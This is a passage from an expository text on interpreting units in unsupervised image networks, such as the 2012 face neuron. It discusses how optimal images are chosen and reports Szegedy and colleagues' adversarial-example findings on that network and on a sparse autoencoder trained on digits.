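This finding is relevant to the Montreal procedure, which searched from nine starting points and kept the image with the highest activation. The 2026 study recommends choosing representative images by inspection instead, but a researcher who expects a face may then choose the image that looks most like one. Showing all the results, as the Montreal report did for a few units, avoids both problems. Le and colleagues published one optimal image for each of the 2012 face and cat neurons. New searches from different starting points would show how typical those images were.

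### A test on the 2012 network itself

Szegedy and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize cars from the 2012 network's top-layer features, without changing the network's own weights. They then searched for small changes to photographs that would make the classifier fail. They found changes, barely visible to a person, that stopped it from recognizing cars it had previously recognized. Such altered images are called adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues did not examine random directions in this network.

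They also measured the effect on digits, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. They trained a classifier on top of a sparse autoencoder with 400 sigmoid units, without fine-tuning the autoencoder's features on labels. Average changes of 0.086 per pixel (the square root of the mean squared change) made it misclassify every training digit, while random noise more than three times as strong caused errors on only 3.1% of them. Two supervised networks with sigmoid units failed at smaller changes, of 0.058 and 0.065, so the autoencoder's features were only somewhat more robust.

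These results apply directly to unsupervised features, and they show another limit of optimal images. If barely visible changes can alter the features so much, an image's visible content may not explain all of its effect on a unit. The face neuron's optimal image clearly contains a face, but fine patterns that a viewer overlooks could cause part of the neuron's high activation. Szegedy and colleagues tested classifiers that combined many features, so the size of this effect for a single unit is unknown. One could measure it by finding the smallest change that pushes an image without a face above the face neuron's threshold, and by checking how much of the activation remains after blurring the optimal image.
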